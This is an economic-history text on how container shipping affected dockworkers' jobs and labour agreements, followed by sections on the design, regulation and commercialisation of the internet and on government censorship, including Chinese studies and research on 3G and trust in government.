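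East London's port districts lost about 150,000 jobs, a fifth of their total, to dock closures between 1966 and 1976, according to a figure El-Sahli and Upward quote from the agency that redeveloped the area. That is probably too many to attribute to the docks alone. The whole port of London employed only about 38,600 people in 1967, so most of the losses must have been in other businesses. Some of these were warehouses and factories that no longer needed to be near a port, but British manufacturing was also declining in many other places.

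Labour politics influenced which new ports gained. Felixstowe lay outside the national scheme that protected British dockworkers. In 1967 it handled about 3 percent as much foreign tonnage as London, and within a few years it was the country's largest container port. Tilbury had new facilities, but unions banned container ships there from January 1968 until April 1970. London's old docks were unsuitable for containers with or without the ban, but the ban gave customers a reason to go elsewhere.

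Labour per ton fell just as widely. Britain lost over 90 percent of its dockworkers' jobs between 1961 and 2001. Even a generous agreement could only slow the job losses or pay dockworkers who were no longer needed.

### What the Pacific coast union sold

The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), which represented dockworkers on the US Pacific coast, decided to give up its work rules while employers would still pay for the change. Some of these rules required more labour than a job needed. In San Francisco, four men in a gang of eight commonly worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards. Union leaders believed they could not resist machines indefinitely, and in 1960 they signed an agreement with the employers' Pacific Maritime Association.

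ILWU's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* (1960) let employers introduce labour-saving machines, handle larger loads and stop hiring unnecessary men. They could replace workers in a ship's hold with machines, provided four men remained, but could not make individuals work dangerously or unreasonably hard. In return, employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. The fund would pay for early retirement and other benefits, and would guarantee a minimum weekly income when new methods reduced the work, but not when trade fell. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

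Only "fully registered" dockworkers and clerks qualified. Casual and partially registered workers got no guarantee, although they were often the first to run short of work. The agreement also offered nothing to people who might have joined the industry later. Eric Hoffer, a writer and dockworker, objected that his generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited.

Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, reports that over a third of members voted against the deal and that younger workers were particularly critical of it. He estimates that the deal saved the industry about $200 million by 1966, but he is hostile to it and does not explain how he arrived at the figure. If he is right, the fund returned only about a seventh of the savings to workers, although they also received wage increases.

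Dockworkers needed the income guarantee less than the union had feared, partly because the Vietnam War kept the ports busy. By 1966 the fund held $13 million, and the union used most of it to pay $1,200 to each of 10,000 full-time dockworkers. A new agreement dropped the guarantee and raised the retirement bonus from $7,920 to $13,000. Container services across the Atlantic began that year, so the union gave up the guarantee just as international containerisation was starting.

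A 134-day strike in 1971–72 was largely about containers. One dispute concerned "steady men", crane operators whom employers hired permanently instead of through the union's hiring hall. The strike won higher pay but did not stop the practice. Carlsson also blames the 1960 agreement for killing San Francisco's port. This is doubtful, because London's docks declined too, even though dockworkers there resisted containers for much longer. Oakland had more space and better rail and road connections, which stricter work rules in San Francisco would not have changed.

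### Guaranteed incomes on the Atlantic coast and in Britain

On the Atlantic coast, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) fought automation much harder. The economic historian Levinson (2012), in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*, explains that the union eventually won a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours to containers. As late as 2005, a charge on containers still financed these payments to New York dockworkers. Pacific coast employers had paid mainly to encourage older men to leave, whereas New York employers kept paying men for work that no longer existed.

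In Britain, dockworkers' protection came from a national law. Until the 1940s, many turned up each morning without knowing whether anyone would hire them. The National Dock Labour Scheme of 1947 registered them, paid them for attending even when there was no work, and guaranteed a minimum weekly wage. In return, they had to report every day and accept whatever work they were given, which some disliked. A new version in 1967 gave them permanent jobs. In 1972, an agreement ruled out compulsory redundancy, so if an employer closed, its dockworkers could move to another.

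Employers could still pay dockworkers to leave. By the end of 1981, according to Hansard (1982), 15,348 registered dockworkers had accepted severance pay in London, 7,879 in Liverpool and 957 in Southampton. The number of dock jobs fell steeply while the guarantees were in force, but the guarantees changed how people left and what they received. Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the scheme in July 1989, and some ports dismissed their whole registered workforce.

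### San Francisco and Durban

Dockworkers in South Africa had much less bargaining power. Peter Cole's book *Dockworker Power* (2018) compares San Francisco with Durban, where Black dockworkers lived in hostels near the port because apartheid restricted where they could live. When they went on strike in 1959, employers dismissed them all and recruited replacements from rural areas. According to Webb's (2019) review of the book, employers then replaced daily hiring with regular employment and kept control of who got the jobs. San Francisco's dockworkers had ended daily hiring by winning a strike in 1934, which gave their union control of hiring. Cole concludes that ending casual work was in itself neither good nor bad for workers.

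Containers reached Durban in 1977, and within three years half its dockworkers had lost their jobs. San Francisco's union also lost members through the 1970s, but it had secured retirement payments and higher wages for many of them. Bellucci (2019), reviewing Cole's work, writes that San Francisco's dockworkers negotiated successfully while containers broke the power of Durban's. He also quotes Cole's observation that the money individual members gained hurt San Francisco's union as a whole.

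The comparison is persuasive evidence that bargaining power mattered, but it doesn't show how much dockworkers gained from bargaining, because San Francisco was far richer than Durban and mechanised more than a decade earlier, when its trade was booming. Durban's dockworkers also kept some power. In 2008 they refused to unload Chinese weapons bound for Zimbabwe, and the ship eventually went home.

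### Following British dockworkers for forty years

El-Sahli and Upward come closest to directly testing how job guarantees affected workers. They used linked census records for about 1 percent of the population of England and Wales and found 397 men who were dockworkers in 1971. The records show whether each man was working, unemployed, retired or sick in 1981, 1991, 2001 and 2011, and whether he had died. The guarantees were in force in 1981 and had ended before 1991.

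El-Sahli and Upward matched 361 dockworkers with nearly 12,000 manual workers outside transport who had been similar in 1971 in age, education, skill, region and local unemployment. Matching was needed because the dockworkers had been older and less skilled than other manual workers to begin with, and had lived in areas with higher unemployment. Without it, dockworkers were 17 percentage points less likely than other manual workers to be working in 1991. The table gives the differences that remain after matching, in percentage points.

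| Dockworkers compared with similar men | 1981 | 1991 | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In work | +6.8 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.2 |
| Unemployed | −6.4 | −1.8 | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| Changed occupation in the past ten years | −24.3 | +11.2 | −9.0 | No data |

Only the three differences for 1981 and the change of occupation by 1991 are statistically significant. While the guarantees lasted, dockworkers were more likely than similar men to have a job and much more likely to have stayed in the same occupation. After the guarantees ended, more of them changed occupation, but they were not clearly less likely to be working. They were also no more likely to have died or moved house.

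Other port employees did not have these guarantees. They had no advantage in 1981, and by 2011 they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to be working than similar men, mainly because more had retired. This supports the view that the guarantees protected dockworkers, although the other employees did different jobs and containers affected many of them less directly.

Dock jobs fell by almost half in the 1970s without putting dockworkers out of work, because employers had nearly stopped hiring and did not replace the men who retired or left with severance pay. Of the 36 manual occupations that El-Sahli and Upward could follow through the decade, dock work had the lowest rate of new entrants. Part of the harm therefore fell on young people who would otherwise have found well-paid work on the docks, and a study of men already working there leaves them out.

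Between 1961 and 2011, the employment rate in districts with a major port fell by about four percentage points relative to other districts. El-Sahli and Upward found only small differences for individuals who had worked in those districts in 1971, so later generations may have fared worse than the people who were there when containers arrived. However, the district comparison does not account for the kinds of industry each place had, and some port districts might have declined even without containers.

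The study has other limits. The census did not record earnings, so a docker who became a warehouse porter at much lower pay would count as no worse off. This matters because British dockworkers earned about 30 percent more than the average male worker in the mid-1960s. The sample is also small, and the results for 1991 are compatible with dockworkers' employment being anywhere from about eight percentage points lower to five points higher than that of similar men. Those similar men also did badly, because unskilled British workers suffered high unemployment in the 1980s, so dockworkers could have done no worse than them and still fared poorly.

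The years after the guarantees ended in 1989 also provide only limited evidence of what happens when protection is removed. Britain had about 43,000 dockworkers in 1971, but employers made only a little over 7,200 redundant between 1989 and 1992. Most of the men in the study had probably left the docks or retired before the guarantees ended, so their later records are better evidence of the long-term effects of a slow, paid exit than of sudden dismissal. The results fit El-Sahli and Upward's conclusion that protection did more than postpone the harm, but a comparison with a country that had never offered guarantees would test it better.

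Guarantees also cost employers and their customers money. Hansard (1992) records a transport minister saying that the number of dockworkers at the former scheme ports had halved since abolition, and that productivity had reportedly risen by 50 to 100 percent in some places. The minister's government had ended the scheme and had an interest in showing that abolition had worked. But if ports could manage with half as many people, they had probably been employing more than they needed. Shippers had either paid for the extra workers or used ports outside the scheme, such as Felixstowe, whose growth took work from the dockworkers the scheme was meant to protect.

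### Automation disputes since 2024

Dock unions are still bargaining over machines, although their members now mostly operate equipment instead of lifting cargo. The ILA went on strike at Atlantic and Gulf coast ports from 1 to 3 October 2024. The strike ended when employers offered a large wage increase, and both sides extended the old contract to mid-January 2025 while they argued about automation. Schuler (2025) reports in *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos* that nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the final contract, which runs to September 2030. Fortune (2025) reports that the contract will raise the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years, an increase of 62 percent.

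The two sides describe the automation terms differently. The union's president, Harold Daggett, said the contract gave "full protections against automation". But The Maritime Executive cites press reports of a compromise under which ports may introduce new technology if it does not affect jobs. The previous contract, from 2018, had banned fully automated terminals and equipment. USMX's *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025), the agreement between the employers' alliance and the union, kept the 2018 terms except where the parties changed them. In practice, the two sides argued about semi-automated cranes, which still need some human control. Employers say American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore.

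At the signing in March 2025, the International Longshoremen's Association (2025) and the employers said the contract protected "current ILA jobs" and would allow technologies that created more of them. As in 1960, workers who already have the jobs get the clearest protection. The contract also gave the union back all the money from container royalties, a charge on containerised cargo that gives dockworkers income from that traffic. The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* reports a similar dispute in Australia, where dockworkers oppose both automation and AI.

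Containers reduced the number of dockworkers but concentrated trade in fewer places, so a small group can still stop much of it. In 2012 a strike by a few hundred clerks in southern California affected about $1 billion of trade a day. Levinson traces that dispute to a gap in the 1960 agreement, whose negotiators had not foreseen that work done beside the ship would move to computers and inland warehouses.

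In November 2026 about 250 security guards threatened to strike at Los Angeles and Long Beach, the two busiest container ports in the United States. They made up roughly 2 percent of the union's workforce there, but other dockworkers were expected to respect their picket lines. MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026) reports that, according to employers, the affected terminals handled more than half of the two ports' cargo. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 21 November, subject to a vote by the guards. The employers had earlier offered to raise full-time guards' average annual earnings from more than $170,000 to $198,000, according to gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026).

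## The internet's design and its transfer to private firms, 1969 to 1998

The internet joins different networks because each can carry data in the same standard format, much as trucks, trains and ships can all carry the same container. American public money paid for most of its early development, but by 1995 private firms ran its main long-distance routes in the United States. France, the Soviet Union and an international alliance of engineers planned or built quite different networks in the same decades.

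### Packets and a common protocol

A traditional telephone call occupies a channel for as long as it lasts, even when nobody is speaking. This wastes capacity when a computer user sends a short command and then thinks for a minute. In the 1960s Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain independently proposed packet switching. The sending computer cuts a message into small blocks, called packets, and labels each with its destination. Machines now known as routers pass the packets along whatever routes are available, and the receiving computer puts them back in order. Many people can share a line because each packet occupies it only while moving. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department, created the first such network, the ARPANET, in 1969.

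Engineers disagreed about how much work the network itself should do. Russell (2013), in *The Internet That Wasn't*, recounts that IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies favoured "virtual circuits", which imitated telephone calls by setting up a connection before any data moved. Louis Pouzin, who led the French research network Cyclades, preferred to let each packet travel independently, as a "datagram". Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn drew on Pouzin's design in 1974 for what became TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) sets the format and address of each packet but does not guarantee delivery. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) has the computers at either end number the data, check what has arrived and resend whatever is missing.

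Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explained why such work belongs at the ends. When one computer sends a file to another, the network may damage it, but so may either computer's disk, memory or software. The only complete check is for the receiving computer to read back the stored file, calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and compare it with the original's. The computers would need this check even if the network were perfectly reliable. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, programmers had relied on checks between the gateways that joined local networks. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data internally, where those checks did not apply. The errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts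 by hand.

The argument still allows some reliability measures inside the network, because they save time. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, the chance that every packet in a file arrives is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of packets. That is 37 percent for a file of 100 packets and about 0.004 percent for a file of 1,000, so resending the whole file after every failure would take far too long.

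### What the design left out

*The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) lists the designers' goals in order of importance. Because the designers were working for the military, they put keeping the network running after the loss of equipment first and accounting for the use of resources last. Clark thought the designers of a commercial network would have reversed these priorities. In comments added in 2013, he noted that his original list did not mention security, and that the design relied on the computers at the ends of the network to behave well but provided few ways to discipline those that didn't.

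An internet address shows where to send a packet, but it does not identify the person at the keyboard. This made it easier to speak anonymously, send junk mail and commit fraud. The design also had no means of charging for information, so a website could not simply add two cents to a visitor's bill, which gave publishers a reason to rely on advertising. People did not need the network operators' approval to start a service. Tim Berners-Lee released the World Wide Web in 1991 without asking them to change their equipment. The same freedom helped people distribute viruses and pirated music, and it made censorship harder.

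Banks and shops later filled these gaps by adding passwords, encryption and card payments at the ends of the network. Because the designers had left identity and payment to whoever built the applications, private firms could supply them and control the resulting records. Some central control remained, because addresses and domain names have to be unique and someone must keep the lists.

### Minitel, the Soviet plan and OSI

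France made different choices on payment and permission. Its telephone administration launched Minitel, a national online service, in the early 1980s and gave subscribers free terminals. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*, the "Kiosk" system put charges for using a service on the customer's telephone bill. The administration kept about a third and paid the rest to the service's provider. The bill did not list the services used, and providers did not learn who their customers were. All traffic passed through a central network, which made this billing possible but required the state to approve every service's computer. After lobbying by the press, only established publishers could offer services through the Kiosk, so other entrepreneurs printed fake newspapers to qualify.

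Minitel was a commercial success for a decade. According to the OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998), 1.2 million French households used it to buy something in 1994, while only 800,000 American households bought anything over the internet that year, although the United States had more than four times as many people. Britain and Germany ran similar systems but kept all services on central computers, and neither system did nearly as well. In *Minitel* (1991), Sutherland considered the Kiosk tariff the most important reason that new services appeared in France.

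Minitel lost ground mainly because its simple terminals and proprietary standards were hard to improve, while internet users could buy a better computer or install new software. Its use stagnated more than it collapsed. Use outside the free telephone directory peaked at about 90 million hours in 1993, when few French people had seen the Web, and was still 83 million in 1997. The OECD regarded French industry's lack of involvement in the internet as a downside of Minitel's success.

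The Soviet plan for a national computer network failed for political reasons. In the 1960s the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov promoted OGAS, a network for managing the planned economy. According to The Calvert Journal, he went to the Politburo in 1970 expecting the support of Leonid Brezhnev and Aleksei Kosygin, but neither attended, and the finance minister forced through a counterproposal. The media historian Benjamin Peters, whose *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) recounts the failure, argues in an interview with CaMP Anthropology that Soviet ministries were free to obstruct reforms that threatened them, while state funding and cooperation among researchers produced the ARPANET.

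A reviewer for Furtherfield calls this thesis specious and complains that the book has little on the scale of OGAS or how its projects ran from day to day. Those details matter because a defeat in committee does not show whether the engineering would have worked. OGAS was also meant for planners and managers, so even with full funding it might have produced a better planning system and nothing like the public internet.

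The most direct rival to TCP/IP was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards that British computer firms proposed in 1977, partly to weaken IBM and the telephone monopolies. Anyone interested could take part, and IBM's representatives joined and steered the discussions. Computer engineers wanted datagrams and telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, so the committees put both methods in the standards, which made them larger and more complicated. In 1988 the US government ordered its agencies to buy OSI-compatible computers from August 1990.

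By then ARPA had paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, and had forced its contractors to adopt it on 1 January 1983. Companies could use TCP/IP for free, but had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards. In *OSI*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) adds that TCP/IP's early lead in users mattered a great deal, because a larger network is more useful to join.

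OSI therefore lost more because of committee politics and money than because of engineering. In 1992 some of the internet's leaders wanted to consider an OSI protocol to fix limits in TCP/IP's addressing, and hundreds of engineers revolted. Russell attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), who helped manage the standards process at the time, disputes this in another message titled *OSI*, saying that the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance until the leaders chose it before the engineers had finished comparing the alternatives.

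Governments could not make OSI succeed by requiring its use, which supports the determinists. But TCP/IP also depended on a government that paid for its development and required its contractors to use it. Two public policies were competing, and the one that produced working software early won.

### How American rules opened the network

AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, had long forbidden customers to attach other companies' equipment to its lines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, struck down that rule in its *Carterfone* decision of 1968. In the 1970s it set technical standards under which customers could plug in any approved device. Competing manufacturers could then sell modems, which let computers exchange data over telephone lines.

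In 1980 the FCC separated basic transmission from "enhanced" services, which process or store information. Telephone companies had to offer transmission to everyone on published terms, but firms selling enhanced services needed no licence and could set their own prices. In 1983 the FCC also exempted these firms from the per-minute fees that long-distance telephone companies paid to local ones. An internet provider could therefore rent ordinary telephone lines, connect them to a bank of modems and sell access for a fixed monthly price. Most American households also paid a flat rate for local calls, so they could stay online for hours cheaply. Thousands of small providers opened in the 1990s, which they could not have done if AT&T had been able to refuse their modems or charge them by the minute.

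From the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that finances research, paid for the internet's long-distance part, NSFNET, which linked universities and supercomputer centres. Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, ran the network's backbone (its high-capacity central routes) with IBM and the telephone company MCI. As Russell notes, the network's managers kept commercial traffic off the subsidised backbone until 1992. Companies that wanted to serve businesses therefore had to build their own routes, and several did.

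NSF then withdrew in stages. It helped regional networks buy service from commercial carriers, supported exchange points where the carriers could exchange traffic, and retired the NSFNET backbone at the end of April 1995. It attached few conditions, and did not regulate the carriers' prices or require them to connect with smaller rivals on equal terms. Large carriers generally exchanged traffic with each other for free, but in 1997 UUNET, one of the biggest, announced that it would start charging many smaller providers.

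The same equipment would have worked under different ownership or regulation. Britain had put its electricity grid under a public board, and the FCC required telephone companies to serve all customers on published terms. Congress could have imposed either model on the backbone. Private ownership with few obligations was a political choice, although the carriers' existing investments made it the easiest one.

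### The laws of 1996 to 1998

American courts had given online services a reason not to moderate what their users wrote, because moderating increased their risk of liability. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it had not reviewed the contents. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy removed offensive messages.

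Congress reversed this in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law were exceptions. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled in *Zeran v. America Online* that the protection applied even after a victim had complained. Review sites, discussion forums and later social networks could therefore accept millions of posts without checking each one for libel. People harmed by a post could still sue its author, but they often could not find out who had written it because the network did not identify its users.

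Copyright owners got more protection than people who were libelled online. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protected a hosting service from damages for its users' infringements only if it met certain conditions, such as promptly removing material after a valid complaint and closing the accounts of repeat infringers. A user could object, and the service could then restore the material unless the owner went to court. Video-sharing sites could operate under this rule, but Napster, a service for exchanging music files, could not rely on it and shut down in 2001 after record companies sued. The same website had to respond to a complaint about a song but could ignore one about a libel. The entertainment industry's strength in Washington is a likelier explanation for this difference than the technology, which did not require it.

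In July 1997, the Clinton administration's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. On privacy, the administration preferred industry codes to legislation but warned that it might reconsider if they failed. This allowed companies to build businesses on collecting personal data without first getting permission. Congress could have required some form of consent for all users, but the law it passed in 1998 covered only children under 13, whose parents had to consent before websites collected their personal information.

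### Cookies, advertising and privacy

These choices combined in the business of tracking people to sell advertising. The Web's basic protocol treats every request as if it came from a new visitor, which makes it hard for an online shop to keep track of what is in a customer's basket. In September 1994 Netscape released a browser with a solution that one of its customers had requested. A website could send the browser a small piece of text, called a cookie, and the browser would send it back on later visits.

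A page can also include images from another company's computer, which can set its own cookie. Suppose an advertising firm supplies banners to a newspaper, a travel agent and a medical site. A browser that visits all three sends the firm the same cookie each time, so the firm can list the pages that browser has visited without knowing the user's name. Kristol (2001), in *HTTP Cookies*, explains that engineers writing a formal standard recognised this danger in February 1996, when they were only dimly aware of advertising networks. In the standard, published a year later, they told browser makers to block such "third-party" cookies unless the user chose to allow them.

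DoubleClick, an advertising network founded in 1996, objected to blocking third-party cookies by default, saying that 99 percent of people would see no reason to change the setting. Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies on. Kristol, who co-edited the cookie standard, thinks they did so because they gave browsers away and sold server software to companies that wanted targeted advertising. That is one participant's interpretation, but it fits the companies' incentives. The US Federal Trade Commission held workshops on online privacy in 1996 and 1997, and the industry responded with its own principles. By the time Kristol wrote, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law.

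Little would probably have changed if the cookie had never been invented. Online shops needed some way to remember customers, and by late 1995 engineers were already discussing three proposals for one. Sites could also store the information in web addresses or hidden parts of forms, though less reliably. But a cookie that worked only for the site a person had chosen to visit would have served the shops just as well.

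Blocking third-party cookies by default would have mattered more, and DoubleClick's objection is good evidence of that. Advertising would have survived. Google's search advertisements, introduced in 2000, depended on the words a person typed and did not need a record of other sites visited. Websites could also have passed information to advertisers by other means, and large sites could still have profiled their own visitors. The change would have hurt independent advertising networks most and might have increased the largest sites' advantage.

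Minitel is the best evidence on how a built-in payment system might have changed the Web. IEEE Spectrum attributes Minitel's relative lack of advertising to the Kiosk, a billing system that let even small services earn money directly. A similar system might have supported many American sites that came to depend on advertisers. But Sutherland reported that Minitel's customers resisted paying the full price of information, and newspapers had long sold advertising even though they charged readers. Cheap payments would probably have reduced the Web's dependence on advertising without ending the demand for tracking.

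France also had a data protection law from 1978, so Minitel's record does not separate the effect of payment from that of privacy rules. In 1984 Minitel's engineers added a feature that saved the last page a user had visited. Newspapers, which competed with Minitel, warned of Big Brother, and customers returned some 3,000 terminals. The telephone administration soon dropped the feature, although the returns were few compared with the nearly 1.9 million terminals distributed by October 1985. The public monopoly was evidently sensitive to this kind of protest, whereas Netscape and Microsoft had more to fear from losing the companies that bought their servers.

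Europe's experience with the Web shows that a privacy law alone was not enough. A European Union directive of October 1995 called for companies to get people's informed consent before collecting their data, and Kristol thought it appeared to make hidden third-party tracking illegal. Yet Europeans used the same American browsers with the same settings, and in 1999 an official European working party still had concerns about how those browsers handled cookies. An American law would have had more force, because the browser makers and the main advertising networks were American companies.

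An enforceable American law requiring consent to tracking, adopted by about 1997, before so many businesses depended on tracking, was therefore the step most likely to have changed the outcome. Unlike a browser setting, it could have covered other tracking methods as well as cookies. This judgement rests on argument rather than a comparison of cases, because there was only one Web and no country tried such a law on the companies that built it.

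## The internet under different governments, 1998 to 2026

By 1998 American engineers, firms and officials had settled most of the internet's early design and rules. Nearly every country then connected using the same protocols, and some enthusiasts expected no government to be able to control what people did online. Governments have since treated the internet in very different ways, so it is possible to check which of its effects depended on government.

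### Barlow's prediction and the case against Yahoo

John Perry Barlow had helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". In his covering email, he complained that the Telecommunications Act, which President Clinton had signed the day before, would allow a $250,000 penalty for swearing online. The Supreme Court struck down the Act's indecency rules in 1997, partly because websites had no reliable way to tell adults from children.

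The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig thought such confidence was dangerous. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, an essay from 2000, he agreed that the internet's protocols made it hard to regulate, but people had written those protocols and could add more code on top of them. He already expected software that would certify that a user was over 18. One version would confirm only the user's age, while another would also reveal the user's name and address. Lessig thought programmers would build the private version only if customers or the law demanded it, and that companies would make these decisions if governments stayed out.

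A French case soon tested Barlow's claim. In May 2000 a judge ordered Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which French law forbade. Rough Type's *The old-world internet* quotes Yahoo's co-founder Jerry Yang calling the idea of filtering visitors by nationality "very naïve". Yahoo said it could not know where its visitors were, but experts told the court that it could identify about 70 percent of French users, and perhaps another 20 percent by asking them. The judge gave the company three months to comply or pay 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo, which had assets in France, removed the auctions from all its servers.

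In *Yahoo! Brought To Earth*, Goldsmith argued that the internet was no more borderless than the telephone. France could enforce its law against companies with assets in France, so large international firms would have to obey it, but small foreign sites could ignore it. The filtering technology already existed because online shops wanted to charge different prices in different places.

Goldsmith and Wu's *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) extended the argument to governments around the world. A government that cannot reach a website can still pressure the intermediaries that connect the site to its users. *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, Gannon's review of the book, retells their example of Sealand, a disused sea platform whose operators offered web hosting outside any country's jurisdiction. The operators still needed telephone companies to carry their data and card companies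 to handle payments. Goldsmith and Wu also stressed that controls can work without being perfect, as speed limits do.

The Yahoo case supports their view of government power more than it supports Goldsmith's expectation that each country would get its own rules. Yahoo complied in every country, so a French law limited what Americans could buy on its site. Gannon also notes that the court ruled against Yahoo only after the plaintiffs had shown that websites could locate their users. The demands a government could reasonably make depended on what the software could do, and that software had been developed for commercial reasons.

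### How China combined its controls

China combined filtering, company liability and domestic platforms. Its filtering system, the Great Firewall, has operated since 2003 and blocks selected foreign websites. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports that in the mid-2010s the firewall blocked 12 of the world's 100 most visited websites and 9 of the top 20 news sites. Only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly paid for tools to get around it. All ten of the most visited sites in China were domestic, compared with five in Taiwan, four in Hong Kong and three in South Korea.

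In China, the government made companies responsible for what their users posted, the reverse of the American rule in Section 230. To see how Chinese firms carried out this duty, King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, set up their own social media site there using popular commercial software. The software blocked nothing by default, but a site's owner could set it to hold back posts by keyword, author or time of day. The supplier's staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this, King and colleagues estimated that Chinese firms employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors, not counting those who worked for the government.

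In an earlier study, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 services before the censors could read them, and later checked which had disappeared. Posts that harshly criticised the state and its leaders were no more likely to disappear than others. Censors concentrated on posts that might help people to gather or act together, even if they praised the government. When the police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, posts about him surged and so did removals, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*.

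That study could not detect posts that software stopped before publication. For the 2014 study, assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 sites and wrote 1,200 posts of different kinds, which the researchers randomly assigned to accounts. About two-thirds of the sites held some posts for review, but keyword matching worked badly, so human censors had to correct it. The results again suggested that the government tolerated criticism more readily than collective action.

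*Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) re-examined the 2013 finding by taking public consultation into account. Chinese officials sometimes invite comments on proposed policies, and tolerating criticism they asked for is weak evidence that they tolerate criticism in general. Both studies describe the early 2010s, and Chinese policy has changed since then.

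### Uncensored news for Beijing students

If the Great Firewall works mainly by making information hard to reach, free access should make a large difference. Chen and Yang (*American Economic Review*, 2019) tested this between 2015 and 2017, recruiting 1,807 students at two Beijing universities. They set aside students who already used tools to bypass censorship, then randomly chose which of the rest would get free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months and which would get four months of encouragement to read foreign news.

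| Group | Students at the start | Free access | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |
| Already bypassing censorship | 331 | Not assigned | Not assigned |

Access alone changed little. Only about 55 percent of the students who received it without encouragement activated the tool, whereas 86 percent of those who won a free video subscription activated it within a week. Students who used the tool actively spent their time on services such as Google and YouTube, and fewer than 5 percent of them regularly read foreign news sites.

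The encouragement began with two months of newsletters about foreign news sites, which had no visible effect on the students' reading. For the next two months, students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Those who had activated the tool then read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week. Many continued after the payments stopped, and at the end 23 percent of the students who had received both access and encouragement paid to keep their access.

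These students also changed their views. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that the newly exposed students were 42 percent more likely to know about protests such as those in Hong Kong in 2014. They reported 21 percent less trust in the government, expected slower economic growth, and were 64 percent more likely to plan graduate study abroad, but they were not more likely to protest. Across all the measures, access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile.

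Fear could have distorted the answers, so Chen and Yang asked half the students about trust in the central government in a way that concealed each person's reply. About 70 percent expressed distrust, almost the same share as among the half who answered directly. The sample is a bigger limitation because most of the students attended an elite university. About a quarter of the recruits also dropped out before the final survey, which 1,372 completed, although the dropout rate did not differ between the groups.

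Chen and Yang conclude that Chinese censorship depends on low demand for foreign news as well as on blocking it. News also spread slowly between students. When one student read the foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In their model, giving many more students free access would leave most of them uninformed, while giving all students access and encouragement to use it would inform nearly everyone. The second prediction assumes the government would not respond, but it probably would.

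### Mobile internet and trust in government

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020 draft, published in 2021) is a much larger study. It compared 116 countries, using Gallup surveys of 840,537 people from 2008 to 2017 and maps of mobile coverage. Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first that let people browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones. Because 3G reached regions at different times, Guriev and colleagues could use difference-in-differences to estimate its effect on opinion.

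In the average region, 39 percent of people gained 3G coverage over the decade. This lowered the share of people with confidence in their national government by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. If the effect is proportional, going from no coverage to full coverage would lower it by about 6.4 points.

3G reduced government approval only where the internet was uncensored, and the fall was largest in countries that controlled newspapers and television but left the internet free. In countries that censored the internet, 3G had no effect on approval, although it increased home internet access there too. Every country in the sample that censored the internet also had a heavily censored press, so comparing these two groups helps separate the effect of internet censorship from that of press control.

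Several checks make it likely that 3G caused the decline. Approval was not already falling in regions about to get coverage. Older mobile networks, which carried little besides calls and texts, did not reduce approval. Frequent lightning damages equipment, which delays network construction. An estimate based only on these delays was also negative, and about two and a half times as large.

The evidence about censorship is weaker, because governments chose whether to censor, and those that did may differ from the others in other ways. Guriev and colleagues checked whether censoring governments were more sophisticated, and found no link between censorship and political leaders' education or previous careers. They also point out that unpopular governments are more likely to censor, which would make their estimate of censorship's effect too small.

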